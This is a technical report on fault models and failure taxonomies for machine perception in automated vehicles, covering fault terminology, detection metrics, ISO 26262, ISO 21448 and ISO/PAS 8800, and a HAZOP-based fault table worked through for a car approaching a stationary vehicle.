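# Fault Models and Failure Taxonomies for Machine Perception in Safety-Critical Systems

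## How a perception system fails: terms and a running example

Machine perception is the part of an automated vehicle, aircraft or robot that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Planning software uses this description to decide where to go and when to stop. The description is never exactly right. It may place a car half a metre from its true position, label a pedestrian as a cyclist, or omit an object.

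A fault model states which of these departures from the truth count as faults, how large they must be and how long they must last to count, how severe they are, and what causes them. A failure taxonomy sorts the ways of failing into classes. Safety engineers have long had such models for hardware, where a part breaks or a memory cell flips. Perception is harder to model because much of the software consists of neural networks, which learn their task from examples. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) give the example of a network that has no bug or hardware defect but still makes a wrong prediction because the input is unlike its training data. The car may then fail to brake.

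Most of the published work concerns road vehicles. Drones and mobile robots also depend on perception, and *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) notes that a perception fault can cause their whole mission to fail.

### From sensor data to a list of objects

An automated car typically carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Perception software fuses the raw data from these sensors into a model of the world (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, 2021). The core of this model is usually a list of objects, with one entry for each road user or other movable thing nearby.

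Information can be lost at two stages on the way to that list. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) separates the sensory channel, which carries information from the scene to the sensors, from the algorithms that interpret the resulting images and radar returns. A parked van may hide a pedestrian from every sensor, and no algorithm can then recover the missing data. Even when the data are good, the algorithm may interpret them incorrectly.

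In the open-source driving software Autoware, a detector processes each frame separately, according to the *Perception component reference implementation design* for version 2.0.0. (A frame is one camera image or one lidar scan, together with the output that the software computes from it.) For each object it finds, the detector gives a position, an orientation, a shape and a class such as car or pedestrian. A tracker then links the detections from successive frames, assigns each object an identity and estimates its velocity. Another module predicts where the objects will go. The planner receives the finished list, with each object's position, speed, size and class, along with a cloud of obstacle points, a map of blind spots and the state of the traffic lights. It may therefore still have some evidence of an object that is missing from the list.

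The tracker strongly affects which detector mistakes matter. In Autoware, it publishes its list of objects ten times a second on a timer, predicts each object's position at the time of publication, and keeps a track when one of several detectors misses the object. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) studies a system whose tracker loses an object only after nine missed frames in a row. The planner can therefore receive a steady list even when a detector intermittently misses an object.

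For this reason, it helps to distinguish the software modules from the data they produce. Antonante and colleagues model perception as a graph in which modules and outputs are separate nodes, each with its own ways of failing. In their simplest example, a lidar-based and a camera-based obstacle detector both feed a fusion module. The camera module may fail because an image is unlike the data it was trained on, and its output may then be missing an obstacle or have the wrong class for one. Engineers can rarely measure whether a module is failing, but they can check whether an output is plausible and compare it with other outputs. The vehicle must detect a bad output while driving, and a designer repairing the system needs to know which module produced it.

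Some newer systems train a single model to go from sensor data to a planned path. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* that recent models of this kind increasingly keep detections, tracks and maps as intermediate results. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data and outputs both objects and embeddings, which are learned vectors of numbers without a fixed human meaning. Waymo says it keeps the objects partly for safety checks during driving. A fault model for the object list applies to such a system too, but it does not cover the embeddings that later stages also receive, whose errors cannot be described in terms such as "two metres too far to the left".

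### Fault, error and failure

The basic vocabulary comes from research on dependable computers. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out definitions that much later work adapts. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for years until an input or outside condition activates it. A service can be wrong in content or timing, so delivering a correct object list too late is also a failure.

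Many errors never cause a failure. Redundancy may mask them, or the system may overwrite the faulty data before anything uses it. For example, a tracker can prevent a failure by bridging a few missed detections.

When an error does reach the edge of a component, the chain starts again one level up, because the component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. *SoS Fault Modelling at the Architectural Level* (Ingram, Riddle and colleagues, 2014) describes a case in which an ambulance call-centre operator sends a crew to the wrong address. The call centre's failure is a fault in the emergency service as a whole, and it leaves the service in an erroneous state, with a crew on its way to the wrong place. The operator may notice the mistake on checking the recording of the call, or the crew may notice on arrival. If neither does, the whole service fails and no ambulance reaches the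 casualty.

Suppose that dirt on a car's camera lens hides part of the image, and the detector misses a vehicle ahead. This is a failure of the detector and a fault in the perception system that contains it. The tracker may still keep track of the vehicle despite the missed detection. If it drops the vehicle instead, the planner receives an object list without it. Perception has then failed, and the car as a whole has a fault. If the car drives on without braking, its behaviour is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm.

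Researchers in perception use these terms differently. Antonante and colleagues use "failure" and "fault" interchangeably. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (Orf, Ochs and colleagues, 2024) treats a fault as a state in which a system does not meet some defined property, and a failure as an event. Researchers also disagree about whether causes outside the system count as faults. Ingram and colleagues do not call it a fault when a caller gives the ambulance service a wrong address, because the caller belongs to the environment. Avižienis and colleagues do allow external faults, but hold that these need a weakness inside the system to do harm. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) counts rain and fog among sensor faults, but acknowledges that the strict definition in the road-vehicle standard ISO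 26262 would exclude them.

Perception also has a difficulty of its own, because a perception system fails all the time if correct service means the exact truth. Salay and colleagues define a misperception as any frame whose output differs from the ground truth. Since no detector measures positions perfectly, almost every frame is a misperception under a literal reading of this definition. A requirement must therefore specify which discrepancies matter. Orf and colleagues allow for this when they note that a system with an error can still fulfil its function if the error stays within a threshold.

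This report uses the following terms to distinguish between levels of failure. A *perception error* is any discrepancy, however small, between what the perception system reports and what is there. The *tolerance* of a requirement is the maximum size or duration of perception error that the requirement allows. A *perception fault* is a perception error, or a series of them, that violates a requirement on perception; it is a failure of the perception component and a fault of the car. A *sensor fault* is a condition in or around a sensor that corrupts its data, including weather and dirt as well as broken parts.

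### Missed objects and ghost objects

Hoss and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty about an object in an object list: its state (such as its speed), its class, and whether it exists. Uncertainty about existence leads to the two best-known kinds of error. A false negative is a real object that the system does not report, and a false positive, often called a ghost, is a reported object that does not exist.

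To count them, evaluators compare the reported objects with reference data, usually boxes that people have drawn around the real objects in a recording. They need a rule for deciding when a reported object matches a real one. Hoss and colleagues' examples include the public dataset nuScenes, where the centres must lie within 2 m of each other, and the older KITTI, where the boxes must overlap enough, for example by 50% of the area they jointly cover. Any such cut-off can change the error count over a difference in position that would hardly affect the planner. Under the 2 m rule, a car reported 1.9 m from its true place counts as found, but at 2.1 m it counts as two errors, a false negative because nothing matches the real car and a false positive because the reported car matches nothing.

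*Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2022) defines two standard scores based on these counts. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, calculated as true positives divided by the sum of true and false positives. Recall is the share of real objects that the system reports, calculated as true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives. A detector gives each candidate object a confidence score and discards candidates that score below a threshold set by developers. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false positives but increase false negatives.

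Neither score accounts for where an object is. Suppose a detector finds nine of the ten cars around an automated vehicle. Recall is 0.9 whether the missed car is in a car park far to the side, where the miss has no effect on the drive, or in the lane straight ahead, where the vehicle may hit it. Ceccarelli and Montecchi give an example with moving traffic, in which the usual measures give equal weight to a vehicle on a collision course and one driving away at higher speed. Ignoring location can also make a detector look worse than it is. One rural test scene in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) held only two objects. Hardly any detector found the more distant one, which lowered the conventional scores although the object had no bearing on safety.

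The effects of ghosts vary just as much. A ghost over a field changes nothing, but one in the lane ahead can make the vehicle brake for no reason. Ceccarelli and Montecchi treat such needless interruptions mainly as a loss of reliability, while Salay and colleagues count a false positive close to the vehicle as potentially hazardous. A plain count also leaves out timing. Ten misses scattered over a minute and ten in a row give the same total, but only ten in a row would make a tracker that waits for nine drop the object.

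These counts are still useful for comparing detectors on the same recordings, and the draft of the safety standard UL 4600 that Hoss and colleagues reviewed calls for both rates as minimum evidence from manufacturers. But a rate alone is not enough to determine whether a car is safe. Hoss and colleagues also describe a proposal by Aravantinos and Schlicht to write fault models for perception that depend on the safety requirements of the whole vehicle, as engineers already do for hardware, but they add that this does not look easy. Liao and colleagues found in 2026 that standard benchmarks and training objectives still treat all perception errors alike, and measures that weight errors by severity remain a supplement to them.

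### A car and a stationary vehicle

A single driving situation is enough to give these terms numbers. A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) along a straight road towards a vehicle that stands in its lane. Once perception has reported the vehicle, 0.5 s passes before the brakes act, and the car then slows at a constant 6 m/s². The distance it needs is the speed times the delay, plus the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

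20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 m

Perception runs at 10 frames a second, so the car moves 2 m from one frame to the next. Perception must report the stationary vehicle by the time it is 60 m away.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Speed | 20 m/s |
| Delay before braking | 0.5 s (10 m of travel) |
| Deceleration | 6 m/s² (33.3 m of travel) |
| Stopping distance | 43.3 m |
| Frame rate | 10 per second (2 m of travel per frame) |
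| Required reporting distance | 60 m |

The numbers are illustrative but close to those of real systems. Autoware's tracker publishes at the same rate, and its default lidar detector covers 76.8 m in each direction, more than the 60 m in the example. Salay and colleagues describe a similar scenario, "stopped car ahead", in which a car approaches a stationary one at up to 40 km/h, also with 10 frames a second. The car brakes comfortably at 2.01 m/s² and should stop 4 m short of the obstacle, so at 40 km/h it has to start braking about 35 m away. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same scenario for work on monitoring a detector.

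The 60 m requirement is valid only for the car and the speed it was based on. At 10 m/s, the same car stops in 13.3 m. If its braking were limited to 2.86 m/s², the maximum for the car that Salay and colleagues describe, it would need almost 80 m to stop from 20 m/s. Perception could then report the vehicle at 60 m as required, and the car would still hit it. The fault would be in the requirement, not in perception. Avižienis and colleagues recognize that a system can comply with its specification and still fail if the specification does not adequately describe what the system is for.

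Czarnecki and Salay expect a full requirement to specify what perception must recognise and at what range, and to set bounds on uncertainty and timing. The 60 m rule specifies an object and a range, but it does not yet limit the error in the reported distance or speed, or the number of frames for which the vehicle may drop off the list after it first appears.

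## What safety standards count as a fault

Safety standards define faults for a whole industry, whereas a rule such as "report the vehicle by 60 m" defines a fault for one car in one situation. The definition that applies determines which engineering measures are required. For road vehicles, two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) define faults. ISO 26262 covers electronics that malfunction, and ISO 21448 covers systems that cause danger even though nothing in them is broken. Most faults of neural perception belong under ISO 21448, but some are hard to assign.

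### Malfunctions and integrity levels

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, to road vehicles. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, not the systems' nominal performance. ISO 26262 therefore applies when a camera's image chip fails, but not when the camera works as designed and cannot see 60 m in fog, because then its nominal performance is too low for the task.

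Malfunctions arise from random hardware failures, such as a worn-out chip, and from systematic faults, such as a programming mistake that takes effect whenever the same conditions recur. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) cites the sensor failure modes that ISO 26262 treats as typical: a signal may leave its valid range, carry a constant offset, stick at a plausible value or oscillate. An offset could describe a vehicle reported two metres too close, but none of the four describes a vehicle missing from an object list.

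Engineers rate a malfunction by its effect on the whole vehicle. In a hazard analysis and risk assessment, they combine the malfunction with a driving situation and place the resulting event on three scales. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, give the classes as follows:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure to the situation (E) | Controllability (C) |
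|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | – | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Severity here means the class of injury. The three ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). The higher the level, the more rigour and independence the standard requires in development and testing. Events with low ratings are labelled QM, for "quality management", which means ordinary quality control is enough. When all three classes are 1 or above, the level in the official table depends only on the sum of the class numbers. A sum of 6 or less gives QM, 7 gives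 ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D.

The car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s can serve as an example. The malfunction is that the car does not brake.

1. The car may hit the vehicle at 72 km/h. Occupants might not survive, so the severity is S3.
2. Drivers meet broken-down cars and the ends of queues fairly often, though not on every trip. Medium exposure, E3, is a reasonable choice.
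3. A driver who is watching the road can normally brake in time, which gives C2. In a car without a driver nobody can, which gives C3.
4. With the driver, the sum is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, or ASIL B. Without one it is 9, or ASIL C.

These ratings are judgements, and a small change in one can change the ASIL. An analyst who chose E4 would arrive at ASIL C with a driver and ASIL D without one. For comparison, Abbaspour and colleagues place failures of front-view cameras at ASIL B and unintended airbag deployment at ASIL D.

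The rating does not depend on the cause of the malfunction. A dead chip and a neural network that fails to detect the vehicle lead to the same crash and the same injuries, but only the dead chip clearly falls under ISO 26262.

The third scale, controllability, is also hard to apply to driverless cars. ISO 26262 defines it through a driver's timely reactions, and *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) concludes that it cannot apply directly to vehicles without a driver. Analysts can assign C3 throughout, as in the example, but the scale then no longer distinguishes cars with good emergency fallbacks from cars with poor ones. The paper proposes adding two measures: how reliably the vehicle can hand control to a fallback system in time, and how well other road users can anticipate what it will do. It offers both for discussion, and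 their class thresholds still need calibration.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 remains in force, and a revision is under way. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 5, which covers hardware. The draft of Part 8 went to ballot the same day, and its scope still excludes nominal performance.

### From triggering condition to harm

ISO 21448 covers what that exclusion leaves out. It defines "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings of specification or performance (ISO, 2022). For example, a specification may omit an uncommon road sign, or a sensor's range may be too short. An insufficiency does no harm until a specific condition of the driving scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it.

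ISO's model then follows the effects up to an injury. Applied to the stationary vehicle, it has these steps:

1. *Functional insufficiency:* the camera cannot pick out dark objects against a very bright background.
2. *Triggering condition:* the sun stands low behind the stationary vehicle.
3. *Output insufficiency:* the perception system sends the planner an object list without the vehicle.
4. *Hazardous behaviour:* the car continues at 20 m/s without braking. This behaviour creates the hazard.
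5. *Hazardous event:* the hazard coincides with a situation in which it can hurt someone, here a vehicle standing in the lane.
6. *Harm:* nobody gains control of the event in time, and the collision injures people.

ISO would call a perception fault of this origin an output insufficiency. The model represents it as a single step, which later refinements replace with a sequence of errors over several frames.

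An output insufficiency does not always lead to hazardous behaviour. If a radar also tracks the stationary vehicle, the car can still brake. The camera's weakness is then a *multiple-point* functional insufficiency, dangerous only in combination with a weakness in another element. If the camera were the only sensor, the same weakness would be a *single-point* insufficiency. ISO gives a more complex example, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. A weakness in sensing sends the car along a wrong path, and a separate weakness in the driver-monitoring camera prevents the system from detecting that the driver is inattentive. Harm requires the triggering conditions for both weaknesses to occur while the driver is inattentive.

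The model also covers false detections, or ghosts. In another of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The circumstance that led to the mistake is the triggering condition, and the inaccurate perception is the performance insufficiency.

Engineers use the same chain to design tests. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), they start from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and identify triggering conditions that could impair the system. They combine each condition with a traffic situation to create a test scenario, and the vehicle's response determines whether it passes. This works for known triggering conditions such as low sun. ISO requires a separate evaluation for unknown hazardous scenarios, where engineers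 must supplement the listed conditions with long-term driving.

ISO 21448 has no equivalent of the ASIL. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, if severity and controllability are both above class 0, developers must assess the remaining risk against an acceptance criterion. Such a criterion might be one accident in a given number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. ISO published the standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, in June 2022. That edition is still current, though ISO has marked it for revision.

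### A cracked lens, low sun and an overturned lorry

Three causes can each remove the same stationary vehicle from the object list, and comparing them shows how far the two standards can be distinguished.

If a stone cracks a camera's lens, which is part of the sensor, the camera no longer meets its specification, and the damage is a malfunction under ISO 26262. The usual remedies are a self-test that detects the damage, a second sensor and a controlled stop. But many front cameras look through the windscreen, and a crack there can spoil the image just as badly. The windscreen is not an electronic part, and ISO mentions its optical properties as something to consider under ISO 21448. Ice that blocks a sensor also appears in ISO 21448. The distinction makes no difference to the planner, which receives the same defective object list in each case.

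A camera blinded by low sun but not broken is a standard case for ISO 21448. However, ISO's overview of causes assigns the effects of a vehicle's surroundings, including weather, to both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, and which one applies can depend on how the specification is worded. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes how BMW assured its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, gives potholes as an example. ISO 26262 applies to potholes only if the description of the car's function requires it to respond to them, for example by slowing down. Similarly, if the specification requires the camera to work with the sun ten degrees above the horizon and a bug in the exposure control prevents this, a vehicle the camera misses as a result is due to a systematic fault under ISO 26262. If the specification doesn't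 mention the sun, ISO 21448 applies.

The hardest case to classify is a detector that misses an unusual-looking vehicle, such as a lorry lying on its side. A detector trained on upright vehicles may do this without any bug or broken part. ISO places the insufficiencies of AI algorithms under ISO 21448. But a gap in the training data is also a development mistake and, like a systematic fault, it takes effect whenever an overturned lorry appears. ISO acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but it separates the two because they call for different measures and because ISO 26262 presupposes that the intended function is safe.

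Werling and colleagues agree that the measures differ but object to dividing them between two frameworks. They argue that much of the work is identical, that carmakers spend effort keeping the documents consistent, and that there can be responsibilities neither framework covers. They also say that engineers outside the car industry treat an inadequate sensor as a functional safety issue.

Perception cannot simply move under ISO 26262 in its present form, because developers are expected to resolve every error they identify, except random hardware failures. If perception must detect a pedestrian within 50 m and estimate their position along the road to within 1 m, intensive testing will always find violations, and no amount of improvement can guarantee that the system will meet the requirement in every new combination of conditions. A fault model for perception therefore has to allow for faults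 that remain after development and state how frequent they may be. ISO 21448 accommodates this better, although developers then have to work with two frameworks.

### Hazards from components rated QM

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue in their 2026 paper that a component with no ASIL can still endanger people, especially in perception, though developers may assume otherwise.

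Their case is a driver-assistance feature that steers while the driver's hands are off the wheel but still requires the driver to supervise. It may operate only on motorways, and perception helps determine whether the car is on one. The car is on a similar road beside a motorway when the system wrongly places it on the motorway and offers the feature. The driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

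They rate this event S2, E2 and C2 under ISO 26262. The sum is 6, which gives QM, and they note that the driver is responsible for activating the feature in the right place. They give the same S2 and C2 ratings under ISO 21448, which requires an assessment of the remaining risk because both are above zero. They assume that the risk turns out too high and add a requirement for diverse sensors to confirm where the car is.

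Both analyses identify the same hazard and differ only in the follow-up they require. The QM label depends heavily on the low exposure rating, since a rating of E3 instead of E2 would give ASIL A. The case is a worked example with an assumed level of risk, so it shows that a QM component *can* cause a hazard, but not how often this happens. Still, a perception fault model built only from hazards with an ASIL would omit this error.

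BMW's engineers describe a similar division as normal practice for ordinary lane keeping. A driver cannot control an extreme steering movement, so a simple limiter developed to ASIL D prevents it. A driver can usually correct a moderate drift out of the lane, so the drift is rated QM. Developers handle it under ISO 21448 with a failure rate they can check on the road, such as one in 1,000 hours. Werling and colleagues consider this separation unworkable once the driver may look away, because safety then depends on every component that helps to detect a dangerous situation.

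### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for neural networks

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 extends both standards to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Skoglund and colleagues explain that ISO/PAS 8800 covers an AI system as a whole and the trained models in it. ISO 26262 still covers the complete vehicle function and the conventional software, even where that software prepares the input for a neural network.

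For the trained model, the specification focuses on data rather than code. Developers must connect each safety requirement on the AI system to requirements on its datasets, analyse the datasets for gaps, test the model alone and within the vehicle, and monitor it in use. A modified model needs new approval before it returns to the road. In the case of the overturned lorry, developers can look for the cause in the requirement that should have put such vehicles in the training data.

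Skoglund and colleagues applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together to a network that estimates the charge of a car battery. A simple conventional monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block a dangerous estimate, so some of the safety requirements can be assigned to it. The researchers point out that such a monitor must be able to intervene in every failure mode of the network; otherwise, some of those requirements still apply to the network. Perception rarely has such a simple check, because deciding whether the lane ahead is empty is itself a perception task.

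Werling and colleagues raise the more basic objection that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It leaves that step to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 21448 calls for such a breakdown in highly automated cars, but Werling and colleagues find it vague about how to do it.

The account by Skoglund and colleagues supports the first part of this. An AI system's safety requirements come from the system that contains it. If the network cannot meet them, developers adjust the requirements or the design, for example by restricting the operating conditions or adding a different kind of sensor. This feedback can correct an unrealistic number, but it does not show which number would be safe.

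Abbaspour and colleagues provide a more detailed test by following ISO/PAS 8800 to derive requirements for the motorway check. The component must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. Elsewhere they call for a confidence score at least five times a second. If each score counts as one classification, that minimum rate produces 180,000 classifications in ten hours. The 99% accuracy requirement would permit 1,800 errors in that time, while the other requirement permits only one.

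These figures also do not follow from the risk to the vehicle. The paper mentions a target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 km. The target is therefore met only if at most one in a thousand false classifications leads to an undesired event, which the derivation does not establish. Abbaspour and colleagues present the exercise as a proof of concept and propose to measure the remaining risk afterwards in extensive tests, compare it with the target and tighten the thresholds if necessary. That is a reasonable procedure, but it requires a reliable estimate of vehicle-level risk, and for events this rare, road testing alone would take millions of kilometres.

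The objection therefore holds for cars that do not rely on a driver, although the missing step belongs to ISO 21448 at least as much as to ISO/PAS 8800. It matters less for driver assistance, because developers can check a rate such as one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours directly on the road.

### Safety cases, machinery and aircraft

Other documents focus on evidence. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe UL 4600 as a structure for scrutinising such evidence at the point of deployment. Because the standard prescribes no particular method, manufacturers can use any kind of perception fault model they can justify.

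ISO/TS 5083:2025 is closer to an overarching framework for the ISO documents. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as applying to cars that drive themselves in at least some conditions. It extends the principles of ISO 26262 to vehicles that no longer rely on the driver as the safety mechanism, and incorporates those of ISO 21448. It treats AI algorithms as software components that need their own safety documents and validation.

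Outside road vehicles, work on AI has grown out of general functional safety. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes three situations: AI that performs a safety function itself, a conventional safety function that guards equipment under AI control, and AI that engineers use to develop safety functions. A pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking is an example of the first, and the battery monitor is an example of the second. TR 5469 is a technical report, which describes methods without imposing requirements. Its planned successor, TS 22440, will impose requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry for the first part of TS 22440, specifies that users should apply it together with the relevant functional safety standards. The comment period on a committee draft of the third part, which contains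 examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026.

For machinery, IEC TS 62998 covers sensors that protect people, such as a scanner that stops a robot arm when someone comes too close. IEC 61508, the basic standard behind much of this work, is also being revised. Voting on its third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026).

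Aviation has no finished standard of this kind for machine learning. Aircraft software is traditionally certified by tracing each piece of code back to a requirement, but the learned weights of a neural network cannot be traced this way. In 2019 the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on the problem. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examined why existing standards cannot be relied on for AI and listed the concerns a new standard would have to address. The committee published a taxonomy in December 2024.

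The committee's main project is ED-324/ARP6983, a guideline for developing and assuring aircraft systems that contain machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, while EUROCAE has also listed 31 December 2026. There was no sign of a published version by early December 2026.

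## Building a fault taxonomy from requirements

ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 call on developers to find the perception errors that could endanger people, but which errors matter differs from one vehicle function to another. Developers can identify them by working down from the vehicle's behaviour:

1. State what the whole system must do to be safe. The car in the running example must stop before it reaches a stationary vehicle in its lane.
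2. Derive what perception must report for this to be possible. Perception must put the vehicle on the object list by the time it is 60 m away, in the right place and early enough for the planner to act.
3. Take each clause of that requirement and list every way of breaking it.

The resulting taxonomy sorts faults by what is wrong with the output. It leaves out causes, such as dirt on a sensor or gaps in the training data.

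### Guide words for perception

Safety engineers have long used the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to list deviations. The chemical industry developed it for flows through pipework. Analysts combine a property of the flow, such as pressure, with a fixed set of guide words, such as "more" and "less". For "more pressure", they ask what could raise the pressure and what would happen then. Software engineers later applied HAZOP to data flowing between modules, with fewer guide words because the data were usually simple values.

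Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, went back to the original guide words because camera images are much richer than single values. They dropped "before" and "after", since the order in which perception finds the elements of a scene makes no difference to the finished description. They added "intermittent", which gives ten guide words:

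| Guide word | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | A relevant element is missing | A pedestrian partly hidden behind another at a crossing |
| More | Too many elements | A system that detects runway centre lines also picks up joints in the concrete |
| Less | Too few elements | Some of the lane markings are missing |
| As well as | An element that does not exist | A Tesla shows a cloud formation as a crossing lorry |
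| Part of | Part of the scene is missing | Part of the road does not count as drivable |
| Other than | Wrong class | A Tesla takes the moon for an amber traffic light |
| Reverse | Wrong sign | A pedestrian who is walking away seems to approach |
| Early | Sooner than safety requires | The car reacts when it has no need to |
| Late | Too late for safe behaviour | An Uber test car recognises a pedestrian 1.2 s before impact |
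| Intermittent | Present in some frames only, or changing class | The same Uber car repeatedly changes the pedestrian's class |

The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 discarded the history of her movement each time its software reclassified her. At one point it predicted that she would move along the left-turn lanes, when she was crossing the road. An analyst who looked only at the list of classes could not have known that reclassifying her would spoil the predicted path. Molloy and McDermid conclude that analysts need to know the system's design and the driving situation to judge whether a deviation is hazardous. For instance, the cloud that looked like a lorry was unlikely to cause harm because it would disappear as the car drove on.

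The method assumes a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle already exists. Analysts describe a driving scenario, choose a quantity that perception supplies, and apply the guide words to it one at a time. For each deviation, they record the hazard, the type of road, the consequences, possible causes and any new safety requirement that follows.

Molloy and McDermid tried this on parts of a lane-keeping system, namely camera-based lane centring and radar-based cruise control and emergency braking. For cruise control, "more" means that the radar overestimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, so the car gets too close. "Less" means that the radar underestimates the distance, so the car leaves too large a gap and other drivers cut in. "Reverse" would put the other vehicle behind the forward-facing radar, which is impossible, so a simple check can reject the value. This check is worth writing down,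 even though it may seem obvious. One of their earlier analyses concerned a medical device that had caused two deaths, partly because it did not respond to impossible values.

The emergency-braking table mistakenly pairs an overestimated distance with braking too early and an underestimated one with braking too late, when the reverse would happen. A developer who relied on it would put the strict limit on the less dangerous error. Analysts can use guide words to remember a deviation, but they still have to work out its effect correctly.

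The analysis has other gaps, most of which the paper acknowledges. It treats each sensor separately, although cars combine several, and leaves failures that affect several sensors at once to future work. The effect of a deviation can also depend on the operating mode. For example, underestimating relative speed has different effects when the car moves off from a standstill and when it holds a steady speed. The causes in the tables are generic, such as "incorrect interpretation of radar data". Engineers would need more detailed methods, such as failure mode and effects analysis, to find out why a network misinterprets its input.

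### A fault table for the stationary vehicle

To apply the guide words to the running example, the requirement needs more detail. Suppose it reads as follows:

*While a stationary vehicle is in the car's lane and at most 60 m away, every object list must contain it. Its position, speed and size must be within tolerance, and its class must be "vehicle". Each list must reach the planner within a set time. The list must not contain an object in the lane where the lane is empty.*

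| Property | Guide word | Fault | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | No | The vehicle is missing | The car does not brake |
| Existence | As well as | A ghost in the empty lane | The car brakes for no reason |
| Existence | Intermittent | The vehicle drops off the list and returns | Braking starts and stops |
| Position | More | Distance too large | The car brakes too late or too gently |
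| Position | Less | Distance too small | The car brakes too early or too hard |
| Position | Other than | The vehicle appears in the next lane | The car does not brake |
| Speed | More | The vehicle seems to drive ahead at 20 m/s | The gap seems constant and the car does not brake |
| Speed | Reverse | The closing speed has the wrong sign | The vehicle seems to pull away and the car does not brake |
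| Size | Less | Width too small | The car tries to squeeze past |
| Size | More | Width too large | The next lane seems blocked too |
| Class | Other than | The vehicle appears as a plastic bag | The car may decide to drive over it |
| Timing | Late | The vehicle first appears at less than 60 m | Less room to brake |
| Timing | Late | The list takes too long to reach the planner | Less room to brake |

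Every row depends on a clause of the requirement. Without the requirement's last sentence, a ghost would not be a fault. "Early" has no row because a vehicle that appears on the list at 90 m breaks no clause. If the requirement did not mention speed, the perception system could comply while reporting the stationary vehicle as moving at 20 m/s, and the car would hit it.

A fault in the table does not always lead to a collision. If perception first detects the vehicle at 50 m, it has broken the requirement, but the car still stops in time because it needs only 43.3 m. Deciding how large such margins should be is separate from identifying the kinds of fault.

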